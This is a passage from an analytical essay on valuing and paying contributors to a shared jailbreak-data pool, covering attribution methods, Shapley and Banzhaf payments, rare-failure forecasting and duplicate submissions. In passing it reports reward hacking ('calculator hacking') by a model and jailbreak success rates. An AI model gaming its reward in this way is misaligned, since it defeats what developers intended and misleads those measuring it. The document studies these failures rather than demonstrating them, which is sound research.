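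- MAGIC traces the whole training run backward to compute the influence function exactly. *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-exact predictions of how a model's outputs change with its data. It requires smooth training that the operator can replay step by step.

MAGIC's scores also predict the effect of removing any group of records. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one calculation covers all groups, because the prediction for a group is the sum of its members' scores. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that records don't overlap. If values add up this way, a contributor adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value equals its leave-one-out value.

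In the three-contributor example, removing a single record of the common family changes nothing, so each such record has an influence of about zero. A's 9,000 scores add up to zero, and so do B's 990. The predicted loss from removing both contributors is therefore also zero, but the true loss is 60. Payments based on a finished model's influence scores would have the same fault as leave-one-out, giving contributors nothing for overlapping data.

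In-Run Data Shapley partly avoids this because it credits records the model trained on before it had learned to handle the common family. But A's records would appear about nine times as often as B's in those early updates, so A would probably earn about nine times as much.

### Checking the estimates against retraining

The most direct way to check an estimate is to remove some data, retrain, and measure the change. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for three language models. They trained each model on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. For 64 test passages, they compared each method's scores with the actual changes in loss, again using rank correlation.

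| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 | out of memory | out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

AdamW-influence follows the training run and accounts for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. EK-FAC is a widely used influence function that approximates curvature layer by layer, and its compressed version shrinks gradients the way LoGra does. The memory limit was the capacity of a single high-end graphics processor, so a lab with more hardware could probably run the full methods on larger models.

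If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.85 means the method puts about 83 per cent of pairs of records in the right order. A correlation of 0.63 gives about 73 per cent and 0.30 about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best result for the 7-billion-parameter model is therefore useful for deciding which records to inspect, but it would be an unreliable basis for payments.

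Contributions would probably be harder to measure in real safety training than in this experiment, where each run had only 16 updates. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that the learning rate (the size of each update) and the length of the run determine one of the main errors in attribution methods that follow the course of training. Liu and colleagues also used one fixed random seed per model, so their figures leave out the error from variation between seeds.

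Results for other methods and tests are mixed. The *LoRIF* experiment removed single passages and averaged the effects over 50 seeds, and LoGra scored only 0.365 for agreement with the measured effects. *Bergson* (2026) removed random groups of data instead, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, and reached accuracy for MAGIC and EK-FAC comparable to the published figures.

Repetition makes attribution particularly difficult. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N. TRAK found about 90 per cent when each fact had one document and less than 10 per cent when it had 50. EK-FAC dropped from 70 to 45 per cent. Keyword search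 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the documents. The three-contributor example also involves repetition, with 9,990 records documenting the same jailbreak family.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss function. With the usual loss, a word's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. At p = 0.99, only 1 per cent of the signal is left, so what a model has learned best barely counts in the scores. The researchers switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

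The new loss also helped in a removal test on real facts. When Yu and colleagues deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 8 per cent when the ranking used the old loss and 40 per cent when it used the new one. For an operator, this means that the choice of loss, which few contributors would notice, could change who gets paid.

### Noise from random seeds

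Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because a random seed sets the order of the records and the starting values of any new parameters. Part of any measured contribution is therefore due to chance. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that fixing the order and the starting values makes the output depend on the data alone. The operator then gets the same measurement every time, but a different seed could have given another one.

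*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, notes that data seen later has more influence. It distinguishes a record's average contribution across training runs with reshuffled data from its contribution to one particular model, and criticizes researchers for often confusing the two. Paying for the average contribution seems fairer, since nobody should earn more because their records happened to come last. But a lab that deploys one model could object to payments based on many models it never built.

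Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, may make contributions even harder to measure. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes three training runs that used identical settings to teach a model the same behaviour. On 20 test prompts, the behaviour's strength was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. None of the runs met the standard the researchers had set in advance for tracing the behaviour back to particular attempts.

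Wang and Jia base their case for the Banzhaf value on a proof about this kind of noise. They showed that, among payment rules based on semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most error in the value function before it might rank two contributors in the wrong order.

Suppose there are six labs, and each of the 64 scores, one for every possible group of labs, has an independent random error of about one point. A leave-one-out value is the difference between two scores, so its error is about 1.4 points. The Shapley value uses all 64 scores but gives extra weight to very small and very large groups, so its error is about 0.38 points. The Banzhaf value weights all groups equally, which reduces the error to 0.25 points.

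For six labs, this is a weak reason to give up the Shapley value, whose payments always add up to the worth of the pool. Training about 2.3 times as many models would make it as precise as the Banzhaf value. The case for the Banzhaf value is stronger when each training run is expensive. Neither rule helps with systematic errors, such as a proxy that consistently undervalues one kind of record.

### Attribution of safety behaviour

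The research closest to a safety pool mostly uses attribution to find harmful training data. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, DABUF, in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They mixed 97 unsafe responses from the ToxicChat dataset, along with 127 safe responses to unsafe prompts, into 41,573 ordinary conversations. DABUF then ranked all the records by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe examples.

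DABUF scored 52.0 and the best safety classifier, Wildguard, scored 44.5 on a detection measure that reaches 100 when every unsafe record ranks above every safe one. Wildguard scored higher, 85.9 to DABUF's 74.1, when the unsafe examples came from another dataset, XSTest-Response. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's explicit harms, which resemble Wildguard's training data.

They also removed the 100 records that each method ranked as most suspicious and retrained two language models. In all four comparisons, attacks succeeded less often after filtering with DABUF than with Wildguard. But the tests had only 30 and 20 prompts, and the differences were between one and four prompts.

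DABUF needs some known examples of unsafe data before it can find more. A long jailbroken response consists mostly of harmless words, which obscure the signal from the dangerous part. Pan and colleagues therefore used a classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training records, checked these by hand and used the confirmed ones as the target. For a new kind of failure like C's, there may be no classifier that can pick out the first examples.

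Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test with 10,000 harmless conversations and fewer than 100 unsafe ones. They mainly wanted to know what happens when the training data also contains safe refusals of harmful requests. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding refusals lowered the detection score of LESS, an attribution method that compares gradients, from 0.627 to 0.372 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Wildguard's score fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods misclassified many refusals as unsafe data because the two look alike.

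A method that can't distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer would be a serious problem for a shared pool, where a typical record pairs a harmful prompt with the desired refusal. Such a method could charge a contributor for records that made the model safer.

Fewer studies look at which examples teach a model to refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) treats refusal as a policy built from interpretable features inside the model, and examines how a single training step on one prompt and response changes that policy. It also cites earlier findings that small amounts of safety data can strongly affect refusals, while making the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. A payment rule based only on blocked attacks would not account for those refusals of harmless requests.

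*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) tests resistance to jailbreaks in models trained on jailbreak prompts chosen either at random or using the model's internal representations. The researchers use two harmless examples for every harmful one and draw the refusals from 20 stock sentences, so any difference in resistance should come from the choice of prompts. The test can show whether one set of jailbreaks is better than another, but it does not assign a value to each record.

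### From finding bad data to pricing good data

Success at finding harmful records is weak evidence that a method can price useful ones. Filtering only requires a roughly correct ranking around a cut-off, while pricing requires the right amount for every contributor. If a method doubled the scores of its top 100 records, a filter would remove the same records, but a contributor paid by score would receive twice as much for them.

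Attribution also has a poorer record at choosing good data. Jiao and colleagues used LESS, an attribution method, to select fine-tuning data. The resulting models scored 60.0 on general knowledge, 59.5 on maths and 64.2 on reasoning, below the averages of 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 for models trained on random selections. LESS also used about 11 times as much computing power.

Liu and colleagues had more success. They fine-tuned a model to summarise chats using general instruction data, and dropped the half of each batch that an attribution method scored lowest. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.31 to 5.11. However, training on all the data had gradually made the model worse at the task, so much of the gain may have come from removing unsuitable examples, which is closer to finding bad data than to pricing good data.

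Pricing errors would also be proportionally larger for contributors with fewer records. Suppose the random error in each record's score is as large as the score itself, and the errors are independent. They would largely cancel out over A's 9,000 records, leaving an error of about 1 per cent in A's total. C, which contributed the rare failure, has only ten records, so its total would be off by about 32 per cent, making its pay by far the most uncertain.

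Even with better estimates, access would still be an obstacle. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "still largely unsolved" and notes that attribution requires transparency about training data, which commercial services do not provide. Gradient methods also need the model's parameters, and some need a record of the training run. A user lab would have to either give the operator access to its model or calculate its own bill. With a small classifier, the operator could do all the training itself, and contributors could ask an auditor to repeat it.

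## How much do payments depend on the test that sets the value?

Even with perfect measurements, C's $40 payment would depend on how the operator scored the pool. The Shapley value divides whatever the value function measures, and the three-contributor example assumed that covering the common family is worth 60 and covering the rare failure is worth 40.

Suppose the operator instead scores a model by the percentage of test attacks it handles safely. In the test, 99.9 per cent of the prompts come from the common family and 0.1 per cent show the rare failure. The starting model fails on every prompt. Either A's or B's records are enough to fix the common failures, and C's records fix the rare ones. A and B therefore each add 99.9 points alone and the same 99.9 points together, while C adds 0.1 to any group. The Shapley payments are $49.95 for A, $49.95 for B and $0.10 for C. The same formula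 paid C $40 under the previous scoring, but C now gets the 10 cents it got when the operator counted records.

An operator could easily defend this test if the mix matched what attackers send. But C's pay would then depend on luck. If the operator drew 1,000 prompts at random from this mix, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none showed the rare failure, in which case C would get nothing. For C to earn $40, the rare failure would have to make up 40 per cent of the test, so the operator effectively sets the prices by choosing the mix.

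### Choices that leave the model unchanged

The operator also has to choose a metric to turn the test results into a score. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters on eight small public datasets. They kept the model, the test examples and the sampled joining orders the same, and valued each training example twice, using two standard metrics for classifiers. The first was accuracy, the share of correct answers. The second was the F1 score, which combines the share of real positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

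For Shapley values, the rank correlation between the two valuations ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.47 on another, where nearly three-quarters of pairs of examples were ranked in the opposite order.

The Banzhaf value gave steadier rankings on seven of the eight datasets. It puts most of its weight on middle-sized groups, where accuracy and F1 gave the most similar measures of what an example adds in at least one dataset. But this advantage disappeared with some other metrics. On one dataset, the correlation between results using accuracy and results using log-loss, which also accounts for the classifier's confidence, was −0.53 for the Banzhaf value and 0.55 for the Shapley value.

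A safety pool would face a similar choice about how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness. Tamine and colleagues use these two goals as an example but did not test them. Suppose C's records add 40 points of harmlessness but make the model refuse some ordinary chemistry questions, which lowers helpfulness by 10 points. If helpfulness counts for a share w of the total score, C's records are worth 40(1 − w) − 10w, or 40 − 50w. They are worth 15 points when the two goals count equally. If w is above 0.8, their value is negative and C would owe the pool money, even though C had found a dangerous failure.

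Contributors might at least expect to be consulted about that weight. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied three choices that are easier to overlook. None of them changes the model trained on the full data, but each changes who gets credit for it:

- What a very small group is worth. The Shapley value depends partly on models trained on very little data, which may not make sense. A standard regression with 100 variables, for instance, has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. The operator could use a simpler method for small groups or treat them as worthless. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, by default ignores groups of fewer than five records.
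- The scale of the score. If the operator squares every score, the better of two models is still the better one, but the gaps between them change. Diehl and Wilson compared mean squared error with its square root.
- The cost of a false alarm. For a safety classifier, this is the cost of blocking a harmless request. Diehl and Wilson varied it from 1 to 1.5 times the benefit of a correct alarm.

The first two choices both change the payments in the three-contributor example, with its original values of 60 and 40. If the operator decides that ten records are too few to train anything, C alone is worth 0 instead of 40, and every other group keeps its value. C's Shapley payment falls to $26.67, and A and B get $36.67 each. If the operator instead squares the scores and rescales them so that the full pool is still worth 100, C's payment rises to $48.

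Diehl and Wilson ran their experiments on three classification and two regression tasks. In a credit dataset, the rule for small groups alone could change the median record's payment by about five times the average payment, and some payments by up to 15 times. The Banzhaf value was much less sensitive to this rule because it gives small groups less weight, but it was about as unstable as the Shapley value under the other two choices. Depending on the choice, 2 to 5 per cent of records could move into or out of the bottom tenth, which matters if an operator discards the lowest-ranked data.

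These were single records in small datasets, but a contributor may supply many records. The changes did not fully cancel out within random groups containing a tenth of the data, so an operator could still raise a whole group's pay by its choice of value function.

### Picking a test to suit a contributor

A dishonest operator could favour certain contributors without falsifying any results. It would list several value functions it could justify, calculate the payments under each, and announce the one that pays those contributors most. Diehl and Wilson describe this as among the simplest manipulations and the hardest to detect.

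The search can also take little computation. To choose the weight given to false alarms, the operator needs to calculate each contributor's effect on correct alarms and on false alarms only once. Before any rescaling, a contributor's pay is the first effect minus the weight times the second, so any favoured group always earns the most at either the lowest or the highest weight that the operator can defend.

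An operator could cite the same paper to justify favouring either A or C. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) criticises many safety tests for using "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". It shows that a representative sample of real conversations predicts a model's everyday behaviour better, which supports favouring A. But it also calls traditional tests crucial for capturing tail risks, meaning very rare but serious failures, and an operator could use that to favour C. Both points are correct, but they lead to very different payments.

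So publishing the value function would not be enough. Diehl and Wilson suggest having the participants agree on it, recording how it was chosen, or limiting the options through regulation. An honest operator could also run the dishonest operator's search and publish the highest and lowest payment each contributor would get under any reasonable value function. Tamine and colleagues offer a single score for how easily a ranking changes with the metric, which takes almost no extra computation once the values are known.

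The simplest safeguard is probably to fix the value function before anyone submits data, so that the operator can't see which contributors it favours. But a test written in advance may leave out failures that nobody has thought of yet, and data on those failures would be the most useful to the pool.

### Weighting by expected harm

One way to give rare failures more weight is to score the pool by the harm it prevents. A failure's expected annual harm is the average number of incidents it causes in a year times the cost of each. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the common family causes 1,000 incidents a year at $60 each, or $60,000. The rare failure has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $4 million incident, so its expected annual harm is $40,000. If the records prevent all of this harm, the common family accounts for 60 per cent of the benefit and the rare failure for 40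 per cent, as in the original example.

But if somebody puts the severe incident at $40 million instead, C's share rises to about 87 per cent, and A and B get only $6.52 each. Here is C's share of the $100 for different estimates of the rare failure:

| Yearly chance of the severe incident | It costs $4 million | It costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6.25 | $40.00 |
| 1% | $40.00 | $86.96 |
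| 10% | $86.96 | $98.52 |

Existing severity scales are too narrow to replace these dollar figures. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, scores each response as

$$S = H_q \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8}$$

H is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. E is how usable the response is, and N is how much it adds to what the person could already find out, each rated from 1 to 4. A response to one of the most hazardous questions therefore counts five times as much as an equally usable and novel response to one of the mildest. If the operator gave the rare prompts in the 99.9 per cent test five times the weight of the common ones, C's pay would rise from 10 cents to 50 cents. As with record counts, reaching $40 would take a weight of 666.

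*Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates likelihood and severity separately, each from 1 to 7. The likelihood rating depends on the user, so advice to take on major debt gets the top rating if the user has no income. This is a sensible way to judge a response, and the same jailbreak is presumably more dangerous when a trained chemist uses it. But the likelihood ratings run from "negligible" to "virtually certain", and those probabilities differ by much more than a factor of seven, so multiplying the two ratings would not give expected harm.

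### Scoring the worst case

An operator that doesn't trust any estimate of frequency could score the pool by how badly it might do. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Data Valuation*, developed such a method for groups that can't agree on a test. One of their examples is a set of hospitals that pool data to predict admissions, when other hospitals with different patients may join later. They judge a model f by its average error on the least favourable test mix within a set distance of a reference mix:

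$$R(f)=\sup_{Q:\,\chi^2(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\bigl[\text{error of } f \text{ on } x\bigr]$$

P is the reference mix, Q is any other mix, and ε is the greatest distance allowed between them. Data is valuable if it lowers the worst-case error over all mixes Q within ε of P.

With only two kinds of prompt, the distance is (s − r)²/(r(1 − r)), where r is the rare failure's share of the reference mix and s is its share of the alternative. If r is 0.1 per cent and ε is 10, the highest value in one of Lin and colleagues' illustrations, s can be up to about 10 per cent. The Shapley value would then give C $6.73. For C to get $40, ε would have to be about 360. If the operator allows every possible mix, a model is scored on its weakest kind of prompt, and C gets $66.67 while A and B get $16.67 each. This is the same split as in Shapley's glove market, because the common records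 are worthless without the rare ones and A and B are substitutes for each other. With this method, the parties would therefore argue about ε instead of how frequent the rare failure is.

It also gives no weight to a failure that is missing from the reference mix. If r is zero, no permitted alternative can include the failure, however large ε is. The operator would have to add C's failure to the reference mix after C reported it.

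Lin and colleagues can't calculate the worst-case error directly, so they instead measure how much the model changes when they remove a record. They prove that this change limits how much the worst-case error can rise, for some simple models and for very wide neural networks. Under their measure, a record is worth more if few others resemble it, which would help C and hurt A. However, a large change in the model isn't necessarily an improvement, so a strange but useless record could also score well.

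In tests on datasets such as housing prices and hospital admissions, the method beat others at choosing which data to keep or remove. *Eigen-Value* (2025) says existing methods of this kind take too much computation to be practical, and proposes an approach that needs less.

When there is no agreed reference mix, *Data Distribution Valuation* (2024) uses a mixture of the sellers' own data. If an operator built a test this way and weighted the data by number of records, the rare failure would make up 0.1 per cent of the test, and C would again get 10 cents. If the operator gave each contributor's data equal weight instead, the rare failure would make up a third of the test, and all three contributors would get $33.33 each.

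### Separate budgets for each kind of harm

The operator could also set a fixed budget for each category of harm and run a separate Shapley calculation within each. Budgets of $60 for common jailbreaks and $40 for the rare category would reproduce the original payments. By additivity, this is the same as one calculation with those weights, so it doesn't make the weights more accurate. But it lets contributors see and dispute the weights, and adding many common records can't reduce what C receives.

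Payments then depend on where the operator draws the category boundaries. If the operator split the common family into English and French prompts and gave each its own $40 budget, A and B could collect $80 between them for the same trick. A failure that doesn't fit any category would earn nothing unless the operator set aside some money for unexpected failures.

The operator would also have to be willing to leave money unspent. Suppose C were the only contributor in its category but its records blocked only 5 per cent of the attacks. Dividing the whole budget would still give C $40, while paying in proportion to the risk removed would give it $2 and leave $38 for someone with a better solution. Bounties with fixed rewards for each level of severity are similar, but they pay for a finding rather than its measured effect on a model.

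### Who could estimate the harm?

Labs can predict reasonably well how often common failures will occur. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often that model would misbehave after release. Across three models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate OpenAI later measured.

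That would help in deciding where to look for problems, but payments are sensitive to much smaller errors. If the operator's estimate for the common family were off by a factor of two in either direction, C's pay could range from $25 to $57. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The forecast for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted), was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

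An operator could make some of these estimates without the labs' private records. Williams and colleagues also tried public chat data, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts. Neither source would reveal a failure like C's, though, because the study's threshold for detecting new misbehaviour was about 0.003 per cent, or one conversation in 33,000.

Forecasting anything rarer requires extrapolation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt that fails today may work once in a thousand tries. Their method has four steps:

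1. Estimate, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model gives the dangerous response.
2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to see how dangerous the worst prompt would be among many more prompts.

When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for an event that had not yet occurred in testing, but in the table above, an error of a factor of ten changes C's pay from $40 to either $6.25 or $86.96.

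The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. They tried forecasting the probability that a response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 language models. In one example, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 63. An error of that size in the yearly chance of the severe incident would cut C's pay from $40 to about $1. Their solution is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, but an operator would need the user lab's help to do this.

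Once C has reported its failure, the operator knows about it and can test for it directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with fewer samples, by altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

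Their results also show why one try per prompt is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of harmful requests when they took only its most likely response, but to 74 per cent at least once when they sampled 10,000 responses per request. Innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so C's ten transcripts might give a poor idea of how dangerous the underlying failure is. The operator would need to test many variations.

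All of these methods estimate only what a model will produce. The chance of a $4 million incident also depends on how many people try the attack, whether they can act on the response, and whether anyone stops them. For a failure that has never caused an incident, there may be no data on these other factors.

### When labs value the pool differently

Suppose Lab 1 gains $90 from covering the common family and $10 from covering the rare failure. Lab 2's safeguards already stop the common family, so it gains nothing from A or B, but it gains $20 from C. If each lab pays for its own benefit, Lab 1 pays $100 and Lab 2 pays $20. A and B split the $90 for the common family, getting $45 each, and C gets $30 for the rare failure.

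An operator might average the labs' tests to get a single, neutral value function. Because of additivity, this also averages the payments, but the result depends on what the operator averages. Suppose it first converts each lab's benefits to percentages. Lab 1 gets 90 per cent of its benefit from the common family and 10 per cent from the rare failure, while Lab 2 gets all of its benefit from the rare failure. The averages are 45 and 55 per cent, so out of the same $120, A and B now get $27 each and C gets $66. Lab 2 has as much influence as Lab 1 even though it gains a fifth as much. If the two labs split the bill equally, Lab 2 would pay $60 for a $20 benefit and would probably leave.

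Averages can also hide disagreement between labs. If a set of records improves one lab's model by 30 points and makes another's worse by 30, its average value is zero. But the second lab could decline to use the records, while the first would pay for them. A better rule would let each lab choose which records to use before calculating what they are worth to that lab.

Even if two labs' tests lead to identical payments, the labs may disagree about which contributors to keep. Wang and colleagues proved that Shapley values alone don't determine which of two groups of contributors is worth more.

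Separate bills avoid the need for a common test. But they would require separate measurements for every lab, and would give the highest-paying companies control over the tests that determine what they owe.

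## What happens when the same failure is submitted twice?

Even if all the labs agreed on one test, contributors could still shift money among themselves by submitting a failure the pool already has. A contributor might copy its own records or someone else's. It might reword one jailbreak a thousand times, either to pad its submission or in a sincere attempt to broaden coverage. Two teams might also find the same failure independently. In each case, the Shapley value splits the credit between the two sets of records, regardless of who sent them or why.

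### Near-copies in public datasets

The Frontier Model Forum has published no figures on duplicates in its members' jailbreak repositories, but public safety datasets contain plenty. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of entries in AdvBench and counted an entry as a duplicate if at least one other entry was similar enough to it. The result depended heavily on the cut-off:

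| Similarity needed to count as a duplicate | Share of AdvBench entries that are duplicates |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | over 11% |
| 0.95 | over 45% |
| 0.85 | about 89% |

At a cut-off of 0.85, only about 6 per cent of a same-sized sample of school maths problems were duplicates. HarmBench had 16 per cent, fewer than AdvBench. An operator that refused to pay for duplicates could flag anything from a ninth of AdvBench to nearly nine-tenths of it, depending on the cut-off.

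Overlap between datasets looks smaller. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) found that nine of 200 HarmBench items also appeared in JailbreakBench, another public test set. *FUSE* (2026) checked 200 harmful queries from four public sources and found 38 redundant ones, all from the same source. No two queries were identical, so a search for exact copies would have missed all 38.

These checks compare wording, so they can miss two prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words. A red-teaming practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that BeaverTails has more than 100 labelled harmful actions, but that most of its sentences rework the same action. A better check for a pool would be to train a model on one set of records and see whether it then resists the other. The Shapley calculation already does something like this when it measures what B adds to a group that includes A.

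Researchers often remove near-copies when they merge datasets. *Chain of Risk* (2026) did this with seven public sources, so that repeated prompts and lightly edited attack templates would not give some sources too much weight. Which copy researchers keep hardly matters for training but matters a lot for payment, and the original finder can be hard to trace. *SoK* (2025) describes a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Each prompt has a source label, but the label may name a dataset, a larger collection or just the attack method.

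### Copying under a second account

In the three-contributor example, A gains nothing by including its 9,000 records twice in its own submission, because the operator values A's contribution as a whole and A still covers only the common family. A earns more if it sends the copy from a second account that the operator mistakes for a new contributor.

Agarwal and colleagues give the simplest case. Two sellers offer identical data, so each has a Shapley value of half the revenue. One of them then offers the same data again under another name. Each of the three identical sellers now gets a third, so the copier collects two thirds of the revenue, even though the buyer's model is no better than before.

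In the three-contributor example, A's accounts and B's account share the $60 for the common family equally:

| A's extra accounts | A | B | C | A's manipulation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $40.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | $40.00 | $20.00 | $40.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | $45.00 | $15.00 | $40.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 | $54.55 | $5.45 | $40.00 | 1.82 |

The manipulation gain is A's total pay divided by what it would get honestly. All of the extra money comes from B, whose data overlaps with A's. C loses nothing because it adds 40 to every group, however many copies of A's data the group contains. C also can't gain by copying its own data, since its two accounts would split the same $40.

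Copying brings the largest percentage gain in families that many contributors already cover, where more data is least needed. If ten honest contributors covered the common family, each would get $6. One of them could then submit a copy through a second account and collect $10.91 in total, a gain of 82 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when only A and B cover the family.

B could copy its own data in return. With two accounts each, A and B would be back at $30, but the operator would have to value five accounts and score 32 groups instead of eight. If each of the six labs in the Forum's exchange opened one extra account, the number of groups would rise from 64 to 4,096.

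C keeps its $40 only if nobody copies its records. If A resubmitted them as its own, A would get $50, B $30 and C $20. The data markets in this literature mostly avoid the problem by giving buyers a trained model and keeping the data private, but the Forum's members exchange the jailbreaks themselves. Submission dates would expose a copy of something already in the pool, though they wouldn't help if the thief got the records before C submitted them.

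### Penalising similar data

Agarwal and colleagues' defence is to reduce each seller's Shapley payment according to how much its data resembles everyone else's:

$$\psi_i=\phi_i\,\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}s(i,j)\Bigr)$$

Here φ is the ordinary Shapley value, s(i, j) is the similarity of two datasets on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that when λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, copying does not raise a seller's total payment, apart from small errors in estimating the Shapley values. This value of λ halves a seller's payment for every identical dataset elsewhere in the pool. No weaker penalty of this form would always prevent gains from copying, because in a crowded pool a single copy nearly doubles the copier's Shapley payment.

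Suppose A's and B's data count as identical and C's as completely different. Without copying, the penalty halves A's and B's payments to $15 each, C still gets $40, and the operator keeps the other $30. If A adds a copy, each of the three accounts with identical data has a Shapley value of $20, but the penalty for matching two other accounts reduces its payment to $5. A's total falls from $15 to $10, which removes the reason to copy. But B's payment also falls, from $15 to $5, and the operator keeps $45.

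*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) criticised the penalty because it cuts the pay of honest sellers like B. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) added that it lets sellers accept a loss out of spite to hurt another seller. A can give up $5 to cost B $10. That might appeal to a company that competes with B for customers, as the Forum's members do with one another.

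The penalty can also reduce C's pay, which the plain Shapley value protected. Any two collections of jailbreaks probably have some similarity, if only because both consist of harmful requests. If C's data had a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others, C would get $30.31, and A's copy would reduce that to $26.39. In a large pool, these small similarities would add up. With 100 other contributors, each 0.1 similar to C, the penalty would divide C's pay by 1,024, leaving about 4 cents of its $40.

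Rewording also weakens the defence. Suppose A paraphrases its records for the second account, and the similarity measure scores the paraphrases at only 0.5 against both the originals and B's data. A's two accounts would then receive $17.07 in total, more than the $15 A gets honestly. To prevent this, the measure would have to detect that two prompts exploit the same weakness, which is much harder than comparing text.

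If the operator doesn't know who owns each account, it is hard to avoid leaving some of the budget unpaid. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with anonymous sellers, no rule can both pay out the whole budget and make copying pointless. In the two-seller case, the operator sees three accounts with identical data and has no grounds for treating them differently. If it splits the whole budget equally among them, the copier gets two-thirds. This is less of a problem for a pool of six known companies, where the operator can combine each company's accounts before calculating payments, than for a pool open to outside researchers who use pseudonyms.

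### Changing the weights

Another approach still averages marginal contributions but weights them differently. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out which semivalues resist copying. They assume that a dataset adds less the more data a group already has (the "submodular" of the title), and that a copy adds nothing to a group that contains the original.

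Under these assumptions, a contributor adds the most value when few others have joined. In the three-contributor example, A adds 60 to an empty group, an average of 30 to a group of one and nothing to a group of two. The Shapley value weights these figures equally. If A opens a second account, it has another chance to join early, so the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and A's pay rises from $30 to $40.

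Han and colleagues prove that a semivalue resists copying if and only if copies never increase the total weight on groups up to any given size. The Shapley value fails this test. Each copy raises the copier's total pay by less than the one before, and the total approaches what the data would be worth alone, which for A is $60. Leave-one-out passes trivially because it pays nothing for data that has a copy in the pool. If A resubmitted C's records, C's pay would therefore fall from $40 to zero.

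The Banzhaf value passes too. Its equal weights in effect make each other account equally likely to be present or absent. When A adds one copy, the common family is half as likely to be uncovered before each of A's accounts is counted, so each account earns half the original amount and A's total stays at $30. With two copies, A has three accounts that each earn a quarter of the original amount, so its total falls to $22.50.

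Han and colleagues also designed a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the weight on small groups. The table below shows the effect of A submitting one copy under each rule. The final row scales the Banzhaf payments so that they always add up to $100.

| Rule | A, B, C before | Unpaid | A, B, C after one copy | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $30, $30, $40 | $0 | $40, $20, $40 | $0 |
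| Shapley with similarity penalty | $15, $15, $40 | $30 | $10, $5, $40 | $45 |
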